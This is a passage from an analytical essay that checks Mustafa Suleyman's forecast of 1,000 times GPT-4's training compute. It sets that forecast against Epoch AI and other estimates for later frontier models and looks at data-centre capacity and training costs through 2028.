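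It is also unclear what he meant by a quarter of the compute. 凤凰网 reported that in the same meeting he said MAI-Base-2 needed only a twelfth of the computation of a DeepSeek model, which he did not name. Taken literally, this means DeepSeek used about 2.9e26 FLOP. For a model the size of V4 Pro, that would require training on around 980 trillion tokens, nearly 20 times as many as Microsoft used, which is hardly credible. He more likely meant that DeepSeek's methods would need 12 times the compute to match MAI-Base-2's score. If "a quarter" was the same kind of comparison, the estimate for OpenAI holds only because the two models score about the same. If OpenAI's model is somewhat worse, as Suleyman claimed, it would have taken less than 1e26 FLOP.

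He could also have been comparing chip time rather than arithmetic operations. Microsoft's chips ran at about 20% of their peak speed. If OpenAI used four times as much time on similar chips but ran them at 40%, its total would be about 1.9e26 FLOP, or nine times GPT-4's.

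## How the largest training runs compare with the forecast

Suleyman's 1,000x forecasts were about the whole field, so they could come true whatever happened at Inflection and Microsoft. They are harder to check than his promises about Inflection, because most of the figures for the largest models are estimates by Epoch AI.

### How Epoch AI estimates compute

When Epoch AI has figures for a model's parameters and training data, it can estimate the training compute by multiplying them, as in the first formula given earlier. Otherwise it may infer the compute from the model's benchmark scores, and it labels these estimates "low-precision". Epoch AI used benchmark scores for Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, and got 1.6e25 FLOP, a little less than for GPT-4.

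Estimates based on hardware are uncertain too. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed that two Chinese developers' chips ran at between 15% and 35% of peak speed in pre-training. The same cluster would do more than twice as much computation at the top of that range as at the bottom. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can double the total again. Errors of this size would matter if the forecast had been nearly right, but they are too small to explain a miss by a factor of 20.

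Epoch AI estimates a trend of 5x growth a year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. At 5x a year, total growth is 11x in 18 months, 125x in three years and 3,125x in five. At 4x a year, it is 1,024x in five years, just enough to meet the forecast Suleyman gave The Economist. Even at 6x a year, it is 216x in three years, far below what he told Wiblin, and 7,776x in five, short of the 10,000x he promised in New York.

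The trend is less certain for the last two years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) noted that data on closed frontier models had been limited since early 2025. Checking each deadline against individual models is therefore safer than relying on the trend.

### March 2025

By March 2025, Inflection had stopped competing to train the largest models, but other companies had probably trained models more than ten times larger than GPT-4. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, having trained it with more than 1e26 FLOP, at least five times GPT-4's total. The company's Colossus 1 data centre had reached 100,000 H100s in September 2024. At 40% utilisation, that many chips can do about 3.5e26 FLOP in 100 days, or 16 times GPT-4's compute.

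OpenAI released GPT-4.5 the same month. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov (2026) estimates that its pre-training used about 6e26 FLOP, or 29 times as much compute as GPT-4. 100,000 H100s could perform that much computation in three months using 8-bit arithmetic. If OpenAI used 16-bit arithmetic, the total would be half as large, but still above the 10x mark.

A model 100 times larger than GPT-4 could not have been trained by the start of 2025. Colossus 1, the largest known data centre at the time, had been running with 100,000 chips for less than six months. Training such a model on those chips would have taken about 20 months, or ten using 8-bit arithmetic.

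### September 2026

The deadline for the three-year version of the forecast was September 2026. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the model with the largest known training run. Epoch estimated that training Grok 4 took 5e26 FLOP, about 24 times as much as GPT-4.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in the first week of September, almost exactly on the deadline. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly an octillion (1e27) calculations for its training. That is about 48 times GPT-4's compute.

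OpenAI's description of the hardware fits this figure. Greg Brockman, its president, said Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). The GPUs were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, the same family that Microsoft used for its MAI models. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of these chips would perform 1e27 FLOP in about 116 days. They would need more than six and a half years to reach 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute.

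The highest estimate comes from Nesov, who thinks the largest models of 2026 took about 1.3e27 FLOP to pre-train, or 62 times GPT-4's compute, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 is the most likely to be one of them. But Nesov based the estimate on the electrical power that a leading company could devote to pre-training, so it describes what companies could have trained rather than what they did. Nesov thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 might be just as large, while Suleyman's remark to his staff implies only about 1e26 FLOP for the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has also said that most of its 2026 models used at most 1e26 FLOP. Mythos 5 may well be an exception, but 1.3e27 FLOP is best treated as a high guess.

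| Model | Released | Training compute | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 FLOP | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6e25 FLOP | 0.8 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | More than 1e26 FLOP | At least 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3e26 to 6e26 FLOP (pre-training) | 14 to 29 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5e26 FLOP | 24 |
| Mythos 5 | 2026 | 1.3e27 FLOP (pre-training, high guess) | 62 |
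| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Just under 1e27 FLOP | 48 |

The three-year version of the forecast therefore failed. The largest known model was between 1/40 and 1/16 of the size Suleyman had predicted.

A secret training run is very unlikely to have reached the forecast size. Meta's Prometheus, the largest known data centre in late May 2026, had capacity equal to 760,000 H100s and would have needed more than two years for such a run. A company could have combined several sites, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in total at the end of 2025. Those chips would have needed nearly a year, even if OpenAI had used none of them to run ChatGPT.

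### Why the record fell behind the trend

The largest known training run grew by a factor of 48 in the three and a half years from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. This is about 3x a year, well below Epoch AI's figure of 5x.

Part of the difference comes from starting with GPT-4. Epoch AI's trend follows the five largest models at any time, and GPT-4 was far ahead of most of them. Google's PaLM, released a year earlier, used about an eighth as much compute, and Claude 3 Opus, released a year after GPT-4, was still slightly smaller. While other companies caught up, the average of the leading group could rise faster than the record.

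The companies also used most of their new compute for work other than their largest training runs. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, or roughly 4x a year. By then, all of that capacity together could have performed Astra's 1e27 FLOP in about 17 days. But around half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users, according to Epoch AI, and the rest went to research and development.

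Most research compute doesn't go into the final training run either. Denain and Wu report that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models it never released. Final runs accounted for about 12% of such spending at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. Their share of computation may be somewhat higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

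Companies had less reason to train a much larger model after GPT-4.5, which many people found disappointing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Companies could also improve models through reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training because the model spends much of the time generating attempts at tasks. A month of it therefore adds less to a model's total training compute than a month of pre-training. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, estimates that well-made models sized for 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute appeared only in late 2025, probably starting with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

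A developer could have trained a larger model than Astra without disclosing it, so the true growth rate may be a little higher than 3x a year. Such a model would have to be about six times larger than Astra to raise the rate to 5x a year.

### Could a model reach 1,000 times GPT-4 by September 2028?

The five-year version of the forecast requires a training run of 2.1e28 FLOP, about 21 times Astra's. To reach that, compute would have to grow 4.6x a year for the two years after Astra's release, or 4x a year if Nesov's higher figure for Mythos 5 is right. Both rates are faster than the growth in record training compute since GPT-4, but within Epoch AI's interval for the field.

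Data centres are becoming large enough to train a model with 1,000 times GPT-4's compute, or about 2.1e28 FLOP. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest data centre that Epoch AI knew of in November 2026, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s and would take about 405 days to do this at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, enough to finish in about 164 days at the same utilisation. Using 8-bit arithmetic throughout would halve both times.

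Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worth it because better chips and methods overtake them, and 405 days is past that limit. Training times have been growing by 1.4x a year and would reach the limit around May 2027, though the date could be anywhere from 2025 to 2029. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, so once that happens, companies will have to add chips faster or accept slower growth.

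Hyperion avoids this limit, but if Meta started a run there on 1 January 2028 and used the whole site, it would finish in mid-June, leaving less than three months for reinforcement learning and safety testing. Data centre plans also change. In December 2025, Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin to manage more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027, enough for 1,000 in four and a half months. A more recent list from Epoch AI no longer includes that site among the record-holders of 2027, but does include one in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, which should reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027.

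OpenAI plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for Astra's successor, according to PC Gamer. If the chips are similar to Astra's and the run takes as long, the model would use about 4e27 FLOP, or 190 times GPT-4's compute. OpenAI would still need a fivefold increase before the deadline to match the forecast.

Nesov projects about 2e28 FLOP for a 2028 model, almost exactly Suleyman's figure. This assumes that a leading company will have 10 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2027 and use 3 gigawatts of it for one pre-training run. A training run that large would ideally use about 900 trillion tokens, but Nesov assumes that only 200 trillion unique tokens are available. The developer would have to repeat data and build a larger model than it otherwise would, so it would get less from its compute. Companies that already prefer to spend on reinforcement learning might decide that such a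 run is a poor use of their chips.

A worldwide chip shortage probably won't determine whether the forecast comes true by the deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic had perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so their compute can grow faster than the industry's for a while as they take a larger share. Epoch AI doubts that they can sustain 4x annual growth for more than a few years, because the industry's spending on chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year. A 1,000x model by September 2028 is therefore possible, but a company would have to be willing to commit one of the world's largest data centres to a single model for months.

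### The cost of a 1,000x model

Suleyman doubted that anyone would spend $10 billion on a single training run within five years, which is easier to reconcile with his five-year forecast than with his three-year one. Altman's figure of more than $100 million for GPT-4 may include more than the final run. The cluster assumed earlier, 20,000 A100s running for 97 days, would use about 47 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $50 million to $90 million at $1 to $2 per chip-hour.

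If GPT-4 cost $50 million to $100 million and chips keep improving by 49% a year in performance per dollar, a model 1,000 times larger would cost $15 billion to $30 billion after three years and $7 billion to $14 billion after five. Suleyman expected a similar improvement. He told 80,000 Hours that each new generation of chips gives two to three times more computation per dollar, which is about 40% to 70% a year if a generation lasts two years.

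His $10 billion falls within the five-year range but well below even the low end of the three-year range. Companies have spent far less so far. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive known training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4. Because chips have improved, ten times the money would have bought about 38 times GPT-4's compute by July 2026. This fits the estimates for Grok 4 and Astra, but it isn't independent evidence, because Poleg's figures come from Epoch AI's database.

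OpenAI could probably afford a 1,000x model by 2028. Brockman has testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so even a $14 billion run would take less than a third of one year's budget. But the company would have to spend its money very differently. If final training runs still received only a tenth of research compute, as in 2024, a run costing $7 billion to $14 billion would require a research budget of $70 billion to $140 billion. Falling chip costs may also help less than expected, since GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

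### His forecasts since 2023

Suleyman has since made other forecasts about compute, from different starting points. In June 2024, a few months after joining Microsoft, he said AI agents would need up to 100 times more compute before people could rely on them. The Decoder's *Microsoft's CEO of AI Mustafa Suleyman predicts GPT-6 needed for reliable AI* reports that he expected this to take two more generations of models and about two years. He thought models were then about 80% accurate and that users would need 99% accuracy.

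This forecast predicted slower growth than the one he had given Wiblin, in which Inflection alone would reach 100 times the frontier by March 2025, and it was more accurate. OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 a little over two years later, with about half of the hundredfold increase if his baseline was GPT-4.

In April 2026, Suleyman (2026) forecast "something like another 1,000x in effective compute by the end of 2028" in an MIT Technology Review essay, *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time*. This time the baseline was the largest models of 2026, which he put at over 1e26 FLOP. Two weeks later, Suleyman (2026) repeated the forecast on X and multiplied it by the trillionfold growth in training compute since 2010. This mixes two measures, because the forecast is for effective compute and the trillionfold growth is in raw compute.

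The new forecast is therefore easier to meet than it sounds. In the same essay, Suleyman cited research by Epoch AI that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. That alone would provide a gain of about 17x by the end of 2028, so raw compute would have to grow only about 60x. Growth of 60x from 1e26 FLOP would take the largest model to about 6e27 FLOP, less than 300 times GPT-4's compute. The same growth from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP would take it to about 1,400 times GPT-4's compute.

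The forecast is much harder to check if better algorithms count toward the 1,000-fold increase, because Epoch AI puts the yearly gain from them at anywhere between 2x and 6x. For Suleyman to be right, raw compute would have to grow about 150-fold by the end of 2028 if the gain is 2x a year, but only about eightfold if it is 6x.
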